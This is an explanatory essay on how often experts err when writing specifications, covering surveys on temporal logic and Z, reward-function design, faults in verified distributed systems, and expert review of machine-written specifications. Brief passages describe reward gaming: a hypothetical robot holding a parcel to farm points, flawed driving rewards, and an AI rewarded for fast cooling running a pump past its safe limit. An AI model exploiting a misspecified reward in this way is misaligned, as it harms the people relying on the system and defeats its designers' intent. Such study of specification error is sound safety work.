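### Faster work and harder problems

Experts could also be getting better without making fewer errors. Someone who still makes three errors in a budget but now builds it in two hours instead of four has become more skilled. So has someone who makes the same number of errors as before but in a much harder model. In either case the error rate might not change.

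Task choice is a serious problem in data from real projects, because experienced developers may get the riskiest changes. But it can't explain the results of studies in which everyone did the same work, such as the wall and income statement experiments and the Personal Software Process course. Dieste and colleagues also set the problems themselves, so the professionals couldn't choose harder ones as they gained experience.

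People given a fixed task may still choose how fast to work, and experts sometimes use their skill only to go faster, as the advanced programmers did when matching lines of code to algorithms. But Wiedenbeck's experts were both faster and more accurate than her novices, so people don't always have to choose between speed and accuracy.

Speed doesn't seem to account for the main null results. In the experiments by Dieste and colleagues, years in industry had no significant effect on the amount of working code either. On the Personal Software Process course, faster developers made about as many coding defects as slower ones. (This doesn't prove that slowing down would be useless, because the fastest developers may also have been the most skilled.)

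Experts may also put less effort into a task they find trivial. The IBM developers, for instance, might have been more careful with a model their employer was going to use. None of the experiments can rule this out, but even if it is true, it gives little reason to trust experts, since a large part of any real model is routine.

### The two-to-one rule

Engineers who assess accident risk adjust for experience using a rule of thumb from Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a manual for estimating how often plant workers will make errors that disable safety equipment. An analyst looks up the normal probability of an error, such as misreading a meter, and multiplies it by a factor for stress and skill. Workers with less than six months in the job count as novices.

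The table gives the 1983 edition's multipliers as Panko reports them. Step-by-step tasks follow a formal procedure, while dynamic tasks involve diagnosis, decisions and keeping track of several things at once.

| Stress | Step-by-step, skilled | Step-by-step, novice | Dynamic, skilled | Dynamic, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Moderately high | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

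Novices are at most twice as likely as skilled workers to make an error, and equally likely on step-by-step tasks under optimum stress. Panko writes that the ratio reaches two to one only as stress increases, but his table also shows that ratio for dynamic tasks under optimum stress.

On dynamic tasks, stress affects error rates more than experience does. If the normal error probability is 2%, a novice under optimum stress has a 4% chance of making an error, and a skilled worker under moderately high stress has a 10% chance. On these figures, a skilled worker facing a stressful deadline would be less reliable than a novice under optimum stress.

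Swain and Guttmann said in the 1980 draft that they had based these multipliers on their own judgment and might change them as data became available. The draft has the same multipliers as Panko's table, except that it gives none for dynamic tasks under very low stress. Hardly anyone had recorded error probabilities in nuclear plants, so they drew on other industries, military work and laboratory experiments, and often had to rely on expert opinion. They thought a factor of two might be too low for maintenance workers, but kept it as an interim figure because they had no objective data.

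For extremely high stress, which Panko's table leaves out, the draft gives novices and experienced people the same 25% chance of error. Swain and Guttmann chose this figure as a compromise between 15%, from a study of Air Force crews in emergencies, and 33%, from an experiment in which eight of 24 soldiers ran away when they believed artillery shells were landing near them. Some data suggested that experienced people did better than novices under such stress, but Swain and Guttmann assumed no difference to be cautious, so the equal figures are not evidence that experience stops helping in an emergency.

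The six-month threshold is no better established. Panko cites the handbook for his claim that error rates hardly fall after about six months, but Swain and Guttmann called the threshold arbitrary. They did say it agreed with observations in comparable industries and the opinions of senior reactor operators. To keep the analysis simple, they used only two levels of skill, so a worker with seven months in the job gets the same multiplier as one with twenty years, whether or not people go on improving.

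Swain and Guttmann's novices were reactor operators in their first six months after getting a licence, which required three years of experience in nuclear plants. Someone with that much programming experience would have counted as an expert in the study of the Personal Software Process course. Swain and Guttmann thought that newly licensed operators already knew how to run the plant but needed about six months of unsupervised work to gain the confidence to make decisions when something unusual happened. That kind of confidence would do little to stop someone from leaving a cost out of a budget, and might make them less likely to check their work.

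The work is also very different from building a model. Many of the handbook's error probabilities are for actions such as reading a display, choosing the right switch or restoring a valve to its normal position, where someone else has already decided what the worker should do. A person writing a formula has to decide what to calculate as well as type it correctly. The handbook has no evidence on how much practice improves that decision.

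The other studies that Panko cites for a ratio of about two to one are better evidence, because they compared the errors of real people. They cover work as varied as typing, revising text and diagnosing X-rays. But the gap can be larger. In the experiment by Soloway and his colleagues, nearly five times as many novices as advanced students seem to have got the program wrong. A manager choosing between a trained newcomer and an experienced modeller could reasonably start from a factor of two, but that could be much too low for someone who has never built a model.

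## How specialists fare with formal specifications and reward functions

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether formal specifications guaranteed a win in a game of capture the flag. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved them all would have been right about 50% of the time.

Familiarity with formal logic helped somewhat in this experiment and most others, but people who work with logic for a living still made many errors, often in one-line formulas.

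### One item, step by step

Some participants were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups that work on formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems. Each saw 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case had a small grid with one or more blue players, sometimes with stationary red players, and a specification of what the blue team had to do. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding red.

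Participants chose from three answers. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win, and invalid if no plan could satisfy it or if some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Participants received $5 plus 67 cents for each right answer, which gave them some incentive to answer correctly.

The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Here is an invented item of the same kind. A blue player starts at home, the flag is on the far side of the grid, and a red player stands between them. The specification has three parts:

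always[0,20] (not on red's square)
and eventually[0,20] (at the flag)
and eventually[0,20] (at home)

The numbers mean that each part applies to the first 20 steps. The first check is whether any plan can satisfy all three parts. One can if 20 steps are enough for blue to walk around red, pick up the flag and walk back.

The next thing to check is whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins, and this is where it fails. Blue starts at home, so the third part is already true at step 0. A player who walks to the flag and stays there satisfies all three parts without ever bringing the flag back. The specification should have put the return trip inside the second part:

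eventually[0,10] (at the flag and eventually[0,10] (at home))

Now blue has to be at home after reaching the flag.

Someone who looks for one winning plan will find it in the first version and approve the specification. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants did something like this. Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Some may have rejected it for the wrong reason, which also counted as an error. By comparison, spreadsheet reviewers find about 60% of the errors.

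Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main problem. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some in English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but were not significantly more accurate with it. Length and depth of nesting made no significant difference to accuracy either, though all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

### How much familiarity helped

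Participants rated their familiarity with formal methods on a five-point scale. Siu and colleagues lowered some ratings after reading the participants' explanations, because a few people had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, so familiarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in score ranks. With 62 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.49.

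The scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 out of 30, whereas luck alone would have produced about 2.7 if everyone had had the same 45% chance of getting each case right. Some participants were evidently much better at the task than others, but familiarity with formal methods did not predict well who they were.

Thirteen people rated themselves 4 or 5. They were very confident in their answers, and not significantly more or less so when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right. The specialist group was too small to show whether specialists are worse at sensing their own errors. A difference as consistent as the one among the 49 would have reached significance in a group of 13 only about a third of the time. Even among the 49, the difference was tiny, so confidence was of little use as a warning of error in either group.

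The experiment has other limits as a test of expertise, starting with the fact that the task was new to everyone. As Siu and colleagues point out, specialists don't necessarily practise checking specifications by hand, and experience in finding ways to break rules might help more than experience in writing them. Participants only read specifications that others had written. A computer could also have answered every item, because the game's rules define a win exactly, whereas people have to do this kind of checking themselves when nobody has written down what counts as a good outcome.

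Even so, the result casts some doubt on the common claim that people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but the authors.

### Years of practice with Z

Experience had a clearer effect in research on Z, a notation for specifying programs. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, describes four experiments with 120 people who all knew some Z and had some training in logic. They had used Z for an average of 4.6 years. In the experiment on "if" statements, 40 people each solved 16 short problems by choosing one of four answers.

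One problem was about a program that monitors a nuclear reactor. The specification included this rule:

coolertemp > Maxtemp ⇒ ¬(reactor_status! = Ok)

In words, if the cooler temperature is above the maximum, the program does not report that the reactor is OK. The problem stated that the program had not reported OK, and participants had to say what followed about the temperature. The right answer is that nothing follows, because the rule doesn't cover lower temperatures and the program could have failed to report OK for other reasons. The tempting mistake is to conclude that the temperature was too high.

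Participants got about 15% of the problems wrong. They did worse with abstract problems about shapes and colours (21% wrong) than with realistic ones (10%), although in the other experiments the abstract versions were often easier. In a pilot study, every participant made the same error in translating one simple piece of Z into English, and colleagues will not catch an error they all make by reviewing each other's work.

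Accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with years of using Z and 0.45 with people's ratings of their own expertise. Vinter and colleagues also built a statistical model that predicts the chance of an error from the kind of problem and the level of expertise. The model gives these error rates for one fairly hard type of inference in a realistic setting:

| Self-rated expertise | Predicted share wrong |
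|---|---|
| Novice | 21% |
| Proficient | 4.5% |
| Expert | 4.4% |

Novices are nearly five times as likely as experts to get this wrong. The estimated error rate for proficient users is almost the same as for experts, but that estimate is very uncertain. The data are compatible with experts making less than half as many errors as proficient users, or more than twice as many. Studies of programmers found much the same pattern, with large gaps between beginners and everyone else and small gaps among the rest.

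According to Siu and colleagues' summary of this research, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training people had received, and short courses helped people to read Z but not to interpret it correctly. That seems to contradict the experiments by Dieste and colleagues, in which years of programming in education, but not in industry, predicted better code. The samples may explain the difference. Of the 120 people in the Z experiments, 72 were staff, apparently mostly at universities, and only 22 were computing professionals. Much of their experience with Z was probably in teaching it, and lecturers who mark exercises see many errors as well as right answers.

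### Writing temporal logic

In one colloquium talk, a robotics researcher briefly introduced linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common kind of temporal logic, and got part of it wrong. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Two people who were there later ran a series of surveys with their colleagues to find out how often this happens. In *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), they asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences into LTL and short LTL formulas into English.

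The students were taking an advanced course in applied logic. The researchers all had some experience with LTL, and 22 of the 29 worked at least partly in formal methods.

| Group | People | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |

The researchers made about 40% fewer errors than the students in both writing and reading. This is close to the two-to-one ratio that Panko and others report for different kinds of work. The researchers wrote only 58 formulas in total, so their true error rate in writing could be from about 18% to 40%, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

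A change in the questions may explain a little of the difference. In 18 cases, students in 2021 wrote a correct formula for a reasonable reading of the English that Greenman and colleagues hadn't intended. The team then reworded some questions, and only one researcher's formula had this problem. Without these cases, the error rates would be about 41% for students and 26% for researchers.

Each formula is roughly one clause of a specification, so the researchers made about 28 errors per hundred clauses, compared with the usual one to five per hundred cells or lines. The rate at work may differ. Greenman and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had produced many errors in an earlier survey, and the researchers who took part were unpaid volunteers with no software to test their formulas and no real system to think about. But the sentences were far simpler than most real requirements.

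### Two formulas that mean something else

One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. (LTL treats time as an endless sequence of states.) A common wrong answer was:

eventually (red and next (always (not red)))

This seems to say that the light comes on at some point and is off from the next state onwards. Suppose that the light goes on, off, on, and then stays off. In the third state, red is on and every later state is off, so the formula is true. But the light has been on twice. The formula puts no limit on what happens before the state that "eventually" picks out. A correct version is:

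(not red) until (red and next (always (not red)))

The light must now stay off until the one state in which it is on, so the sequence above breaks the rule in its first state. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students wrote the wrong version. They seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

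The other formula is one that people misread:

red ⇒ next (next (next (red)))

The formula requires only that if the light is on in the first state, it is on again three states later. It has no "always" in front of it, so it does not apply to later states, and if the light is off at the start, the formula is true whatever the light does afterwards. Many people read it as applying whenever the light is on. About 17 of the 29 researchers received this question, and four of them apparently misread it.

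People also leave out "always" when they write formulas, and this was the commonest error in all three groups. Seven of the researchers' 16 or so wrong formulas had an error of this kind. For a train, the requirement that the doors stay locked whenever the train is moving should be

always (moving ⇒ locked)

Without the "always", a train that starts out stopped at a station satisfies the formula even if its doors open an hour later while it is moving at full speed. A program that checks the train's design against the specification would report no errors.

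Both errors make the specification weaker than the engineer intended, so the checker can accept a faulty design without any sign of a problem. A specification that is too strict is usually easier to notice, because the checker will reject a design that the engineer thinks is fine. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the survey data, they also found signs that students had more trouble recognising when a sequence broke a formula than when it satisfied one.

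### Follow-up surveys since 2022

Some of the same researchers later ran further surveys, partly on a version of LTL for finite sequences. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues report the results for five groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. One group came from a 2023 symposium that brought together leading researchers on this version of LTL and its use in AI. It consisted of people at the symposium and some of their colleagues.

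| Group | People | Wrong when writing | Wrong when reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course that used the logic, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| Symposium researchers, 2023 | 24 | 34% | 20% |
| Embedded-systems students, before any teaching | 31 | 66% | 48% |
| Embedded-systems students, after a lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% |

The researchers did worse than the students on the specialised course, but Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly because the groups answered different numbers of questions. The researchers also had just 15 minutes for the survey during the symposium, and only ten finished in that time. The students did it as homework, shortly after lectures on the same material.

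Recent practice with the particular logic may have mattered as well. Only 11 of the researchers said they were knowledgeable about the version for finite sequences, and the differences between the versions are easy to overlook. Take this formula:

always (red ⇒ next (not red and next (red)))

In ordinary LTL, the formula makes a red light blink forever once it has come on. In a sequence that ends, the light can never come on, because each red state requires another red state two states later. Several people, including one of the symposium researchers, thought the formula only required the sequence to have at least three states.

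Some researchers again got the question about a light that is on exactly once wrong. Only about ten people in the symposium group received it, and four of them appear to have made the error with "eventually" described above.

Training made a large difference among students. Those on the specialised course in 2023 got 8% of the answers wrong on an earlier LTL survey, while the embedded-systems students got 36% wrong on nearly the same survey after a lecture and some reading. The two groups were at different universities and did the work unsupervised, so teaching alone may not explain the gap. But the gap is much larger than the one between researchers and students in the 2021 surveys. A logician who has never used a particular temporal logic might well do worse than a student who has just spent a term on it.

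The most recent data come from a teaching website. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, report that about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common error, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers, was again to assume an "always" that wasn't there. These figures don't show whether experience helps, because Prasad and colleagues collected no identifying information about users. The site also gives people more questions of the kinds they get wrong, and the questions are multiple choice, which is easier than writing a formula.

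### What engineers at Bosch report

The people in these surveys were mostly academics and their students. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch who work on safety-critical systems for cars. The engineers reported difficulty understanding formal notation and spotting when the specifications of a system's parts didn't fit the specification of the whole. Most still thought that formal methods could make their systems safer.

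Another part of the study involved 13 engineers who already knew formal methods. When a design breaks its specification, a checking program typically prints a counterexample, a list of states that leads to the failure. The engineers gave their opinions of this raw output, and then of an explanation that identified the faulty requirement and the parts of the system involved. Most said they understood the problem better and faster with the explanation.

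This is useful evidence about what engineers find difficult, but it is largely a survey of opinions and can't be turned into an error rate. No second group saw the raw output twice, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the example. The researchers also devised the explanations themselves, and participants may have been polite about them. People's confidence that they have understood a specification is weak evidence that they have, as illustrated by the 13 specialists who were very confident when they judged capture-the-flag specifications.

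### Rewards that ask for the wrong thing

Many AI systems learn from a reward function instead of a logical specification. A reward function is code that gives the system points for what it does. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the system to collect as many points as possible over time. The designer has to turn a goal into numbers, and those numbers can misrepresent the goal even if the code contains no errors.

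Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a parcel in a run of 100 steps. It needs three steps to fetch the parcel and five to carry it to its destination. The designer gives it 10 points for a delivery and 1 point for every step it spends holding the parcel, reasoning that holding the parcel is better than not having it. A robot that delivers the parcel gets 15 points, 5 for carrying it and 10 for the delivery, but one that picks it up and stands still for the remaining 97 steps gets 97.

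Each number looks sensible by itself, and the code does what the designer planned. The error is a mistake in the plan rather than a slip such as a wrong sign, so a colleague couldn't find it by comparing the code with the plan. They would have to work out which behaviour would earn the most points.

Booth and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed reinforcement learning experts designing reward functions. The experts typically judged how good each situation was on its own, as in the robot example, although the algorithm maximises total reward over time. This led some of them to specify the wrong task. The experts also tended to adjust their rewards by trial and error until one learning algorithm did well, which can produce a reward function that works poorly with another. This is a separate problem, because the reward function might describe the task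 correctly and still be a bad choice for training.

Published reward functions have similar flaws. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks to reward functions from research on self-driving cars, and found problems in nearly all of those they could check. One check is to compare a car that sometimes crashes with one that stays parked. If a reward function gives 1 point for each kilometre driven and subtracts 100 points for each crash, any car that drives more than 100 kilometres per crash scores higher than a parked car. A car that crashes every 150 kilometres would gain 50 points between crashes, although nobody would let it on the road.

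Such flaws are mostly poor choices of what to reward and by how much, so a count of coding errors would miss them. The people who made these choices know reinforcement learning well. Some of them may have cared little about the exact penalty for a crash, because they were testing an algorithm in a simulator and had no plans to put a car on the road. Neither study shows how much worse beginners would have done, so we can't use them to estimate the benefit of expertise.

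### Errors in 42% of problems

Specialists also make errors in material that other specialists have reason to check. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems for testing AI systems. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

The 42% is the share of problems with at least one error, so a problem with three errors counts once, as it would in the share of spreadsheets with errors. If errors occurred independently and each problem had 20 elements, such as the conditions it states and the steps of its solution, a rate of 2.7 errors per hundred elements would produce errors in 42% of the problems. With 50 elements, the rate would be 1.1 per hundred. Both rates are within the usual range for spreadsheets and programs.

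Nobody has counted the elements, so these are only illustrations. The figure also covers only errors found by June 2026. We can't infer an error rate for specification clauses from it, and a specification with a few dozen clauses could easily be more or less likely to contain an error than a FrontierMath problem.

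## The case for relying on experts to write AI specifications

A company wants an AI system to run the cooling pumps at a chemical plant, and it asks a team of logicians and safety engineers to write down exactly what the system must and must not do. The company is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Experts make substantially fewer errors per clause than other people.
2. The reduction is large enough for a long specification to come out right.
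3. The experts or their reviewers catch the errors that remain.
4. Results on spreadsheets and code carry over to logic.

The argument depends on the last premise because most of the available error and detection rates come from spreadsheets and programs. Among the other premises, strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, if reviewers caught nearly every error, the number the experts made would hardly matter.

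### How many fewer errors experts make

The best evidence that experts do better is the gap of nearly five to one between novices and experts on one type of problem in Z, and the LTL survey in which researchers made about 40% fewer errors than students. Some people can't write a usable specification. The embedded-systems students got 63% of their formulas wrong, and a draft with that many errors is hardly worth reviewing. The company should certainly hire the logician over someone who has never used temporal logic.

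It is much less clear that the company would benefit from choosing a logician with twenty years of experience over an engineer with two. Proficient users of Z did about as well as experts, although that estimate was very uncertain. Familiarity with formal methods also explained little of the variation in scores on the capture-the-flag task.

Training doesn't remove everyday habits of reasoning. According to Siu and colleagues, the trained people in the Z experiments showed a matching bias, which means treating a case as relevant because it mentions the same things as the rule. For example, to test the rule that if a valve is open, the alarm is on, a reviewer should check whether the valve was ever open while the alarm was off. A reviewer with a matching bias may instead check the times when the alarm was on, which can't break the rule.

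Siu and colleagues also describe a study by Bollin and colleagues of students on a specification and verification course. The students interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time, but logical implications only 79% and incomplete operations 63%. Evidently, people can know what the symbols mean without understanding what a specification implies.

### A specification with 100 clauses

Suppose the specification for the pumps has 100 clauses, each clause goes wrong independently with probability *e*, and a reviewer finds and correctly repairs a share *d* of the errors. The chance that no error remains is

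P = (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^100

The table uses assumed error rates of 2 per hundred clauses for an ordinary author and 1 for an expert, following the two-to-one ratio. The detection rates come from Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet experiment, where the rate was 72% for one professional and 81% for the pooled repairs of three students.

| Author | Review | Errors left per hundred clauses | Chance of no error |
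|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 2 | 13% |
| Expert | None | 1 | 37% |
| Ordinary | Finds 81% | 0.38 | 68% |
| Expert | Finds 72% | 0.28 | 76% |
| Expert | Finds 81% | 0.19 | 83% |

Hiring the expert nearly triples the chance of a correct specification, but the expert's specification is still more likely than not to contain an error. A 95% chance of no error would require an error rate of about 0.05%, nearly forty times lower than the ordinary author's. The gap between novices and experts was not close to that large in any of the comparisons.

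Unreviewed work by an expert also does much worse than reviewed work by an ordinary author. On these figures, a company that can afford either expert authors or reviewers, but not both, should pay for reviewers.

These rates all come from spreadsheets and code and may be far too optimistic for logic. The researchers in the 2021 LTL survey made about 28 errors per hundred clauses. At that rate, a specification with 100 clauses would almost never be free of errors, and a review that found 81% of the errors would still leave about five.

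Real errors are also correlated, which can make a fully correct specification more likely than the simple formula suggests. If the 100 clauses formed 25 groups of four, and each group had a 2% chance of being entirely wrong because of one misunderstanding, the average error rate would still be 2%, but the chance of no errors would rise from 13% to 60%. Correlation also makes review less dependable, because a reviewer who shared the author's misunderstanding would approve all four wrong clauses.

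A defender of experts can reply that many errors are harmless. If only one error in ten were dangerous, an expert working without review would have a 90% chance of writing 100 clauses without a dangerous error, compared with 82% for the ordinary author. Incomplete specifications can also be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that machine-written postconditions, which state what must be true of a program's output, caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection of Java projects.

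This is a good reply, but it is hard to know in advance which errors are harmless. Suppose the specification allows a pump to run at 3,000 revolutions per minute when the safe limit is 2,500. The error is harmless while the plant's motors can't exceed 2,400, but it becomes dangerous when someone installs a faster motor. An AI system rewarded for cooling the plant quickly might then be the first operator to run the pump above the safe limit.

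### Patterns, tools and process

Specialists rarely write a hundred formulas from scratch. Kaleeswaran and colleagues describe specification patterns, which are templates that tools can translate into temporal logic. Bosch already uses them for some requirements. An engineer might fill in the blanks in "whenever the train is ___, the doors are ___" and let the tool add the "always". This could prevent the most common error in the LTL surveys, though the engineer could still choose the wrong template or enter the wrong condition.

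A vacuity check looks for formulas that are true for a trivial reason. For example, without its "always", the rule about locked train doors is true whenever the train starts out stopped. The checker can replace "locked" with something impossible, find that the formula still holds and warn the engineer. But it wouldn't warn about the faulty formula for a red light that comes on exactly once, because every part of that formula affects the result. The engineer would need to try that formula on a sequence in which the light comes on twice.

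Engineers can also test a specification with outputs they know to be wrong. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), some machine-written postconditions were so weak that they allowed wrong results, such as any number below −1. The verifier accepted the programs because they satisfied these conditions, but tests with wrong outputs exposed the problem. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) similarly found that automatically generated tests exposed wrong conditions that would otherwise have passed.

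Tools can make even imperfect specifications valuable. *Specula* (2026) describes an automated system that writes specifications of existing software and runs a model checker on them. It reported 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. The researchers passed 89 of the bugs on to developers, who had confirmed 68.

Safety engineers rely on process as well as talent, and several weak checks can together catch most errors. Suppose an expert makes one error per hundred clauses, tools catch half of the errors, a reviewer finds 72% of the rest, and tests catch half of what is left. That leaves 0.07 errors per hundred clauses, so a 100-clause specification would have a 93% chance of being correct. With the same checks, an ordinary author who makes twice as many errors as the expert would have an 87% chance. The three checks reduce errors by a factor of 14, compared with a factor of two for the expert's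 skill.

These figures are invented, and published defect rates per clause for safety-critical specifications are hard to find. The industrial inspections Panko collects cover ordinary program code, so they can't show how much a strict safety process helps.

The calculation also assumes that each check misses different errors, but all three could miss the same false belief about the plant. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), mistakes about trust boundaries, the points where a system stops trusting its inputs, are errors of this kind. If the specification puts the boundary in the wrong place, a correct proof will confirm that the system puts it there too.

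The same paper warns that people may weaken a specification under pressure to release a product. When code fails a proof, an organisation can fix the code or relax the specification until the proof succeeds, and relaxing the specification can look like ordinary engineering judgement. The paper recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code. Hiring better logicians would do little to stop people weakening specifications, since the logicians might be under the same pressure.

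### Faults in verified systems

Some specialists have gone well beyond writing specifications and proved that whole programs satisfy them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues searched for faults in three such programs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data consistent across several computers, and together they have about 108,000 lines of code and proofs.

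Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the protocols, the rules the computers follow to stay consistent, in more than eight months. Even mature systems without proofs have many such faults. This is probably the best evidence in favour of experts, because the protocols are notoriously hard to get right and these specialists seem to have managed it with the help of machine-checked proofs.

But Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults elsewhere. Eleven involved the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's code treated each read from the network as a whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash the server. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside them, so a user could hide a second command in the first. Three more were in the verification tools, and two of these could have made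 the tools accept incorrect programs.

The remaining two faults were in specifications. One was in a Chapar test program about uploading a photo and then announcing it in a post. The program was supposed to check that anyone who saw the post could also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty after confirming that the post said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program removed duplicate requests anyway, so the gap caused no wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues then changed seven lines to switch that feature off, and the verifier still accepted the program. If such a program handled payments, a repeated request could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of consistency didn't include this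 requirement. Even specialists can evidently disagree about what the specification of a well-known property should contain.

We can't calculate an error rate from two faults, because nobody counted the clauses and the search may have missed some faults. But the study does show that a specification can fail because of what the people who wrote it took for granted. At the chemical plant, the team might prove that the pumps speed up whenever the reported temperature exceeds 90 degrees, but assume that a broken sensor would never report 20.

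Fonseca and colleagues suggest negative testing as a low-effort way to find gaps like the one in IronFleet. A tool breaks the program, for instance by disabling a statement, and then runs the verifier. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may be missing a requirement. Their testing toolkit as a whole could detect 13 of the 16 faults.

Writing a specification can also expose errors in what people thought they knew. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a verification project found inaccurate code comments and missing safety annotations in the library, but no new memory-safety vulnerabilities.

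### Experts as checkers of machine-written specifications

Anthropic said in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. If models also draft specifications, experts will spend more time on validation, and how often they catch errors will matter more than how often they make them.

Models may already write some specifications about as well as people do. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), 50 human-written specifications (30.5% of the benchmark) passed a strict check, compared with 59 pooled from several models. People and models tended to succeed on different problems. A language model helped with the check, so some specifications that failed may have been correct.

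In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean, a language that lets a computer check statements and proofs. Lean accepted every translation and every proof. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, with two experts on each paper, and judged that 21 of the 494 items (4.3%) did not match the original. (The table in *Paper2Lean* adds up to 24 mismatches out of 497 items.) In one example, the agents had assumed key facts they were supposed to prove.

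These errors were clustered. Thirteen of the 20 papers had no errors, but only about seven would have had none if errors had occurred independently at the same rate. The experts' detection rate is unknown because nobody planted errors for them to find.

A statement can be true and proved but still much weaker than its author wanted. In an example from *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), a textbook theorem covered matrices of any size, while the Lean version consisted of seven proved theorems, one for each size from one to seven. Rechecking the proofs wouldn't reveal the problem, so a reviewer has to compare the theorems with the textbook.

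Experts can catch errors that automatic checks miss. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write two versions of a specification for each programming problem, one that described the right answers and one that a computer could run on test cases. Every specification had to pass its tests and satisfy AI judges. An expert review of 300 problems still found errors in 21, and later attempts to prove the programs correct exposed an error in one more. Wang and colleagues had also proved that the two versions of each specification agreed, but nine of the errors were misunderstandings that both versions shared.

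Machines can also catch errors that human reviewers miss. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compiled 2,705 specifications for 43 software projects. AI agents helped draft the specifications, and people reviewed them. Ye and colleagues then asked two other AI systems to prove that specifications were impossible to satisfy or that the reference programs violated them. This audit found 38 defects (1.4% of the specifications), 16 of them in one project.

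One defect concerned Base64, a way of writing data as text that uses the equals sign as padding. One specification required the program to recognise the equals sign as padding, while another required it to reject every character in a range that included the equals sign. Each looked reasonable by itself, but no program could satisfy both. In another case, the first attempt to repair a group of faulty specifications was also wrong, and the second auditor caught the error.

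One auditor found 33 of the defects and the other found 30, with 25 in common. If they had searched independently, this overlap would suggest a total of about 40, so together they would have missed only about two. But they may well have tended to miss the same defects, and the audit couldn't detect a specification that was merely too weak or didn't match what its author wanted.

Experts don't always agree on whether a translation is faithful. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers compared Lean statements with the originals from mathematics textbooks, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of them. One disagreement was over whether a statement had to mention a property that Lean's own definitions already supplied. *FormalTCS* (2026) reports 90% agreement between experts at the stage that dealt with the meaning of computer science theorems.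 When two experts disagree about a clause, at least one of them is wrong or the original is ambiguous. Of the 227 textbook statements in the *Beyond Compilation* benchmark, 18 were false as written or had lost some of their context.

As models improve, false alarms become a larger part of the reviewer's work. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic check that rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A second review classified only four of these as translation errors. (Claude Opus 5.5 did part of that review, so it was partly marking its own work.)

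*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult such checking can be. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged short machine-written conditions on what a program should return. They accurately judged 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

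In one of the paper's examples, a program reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The machine-written condition compares only numbers with different values. If the list contains 3 twice, the right answer is yes, because the difference between the two 3s is zero, but the condition ignores that pair and can reject the right answer. The error is easy to miss because comparing an entry with itself would also be wrong.

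Suppose a model drafts 100 conditions, five of which are wrong, and a reviewer performs like these programmers. The reviewer will catch two or three of the wrong conditions and reject about 25 of the 95 correct ones, so only about 9% of the rejections will be justified. A reviewer who gets tired of false alarms may start approving more conditions, including wrong ones.

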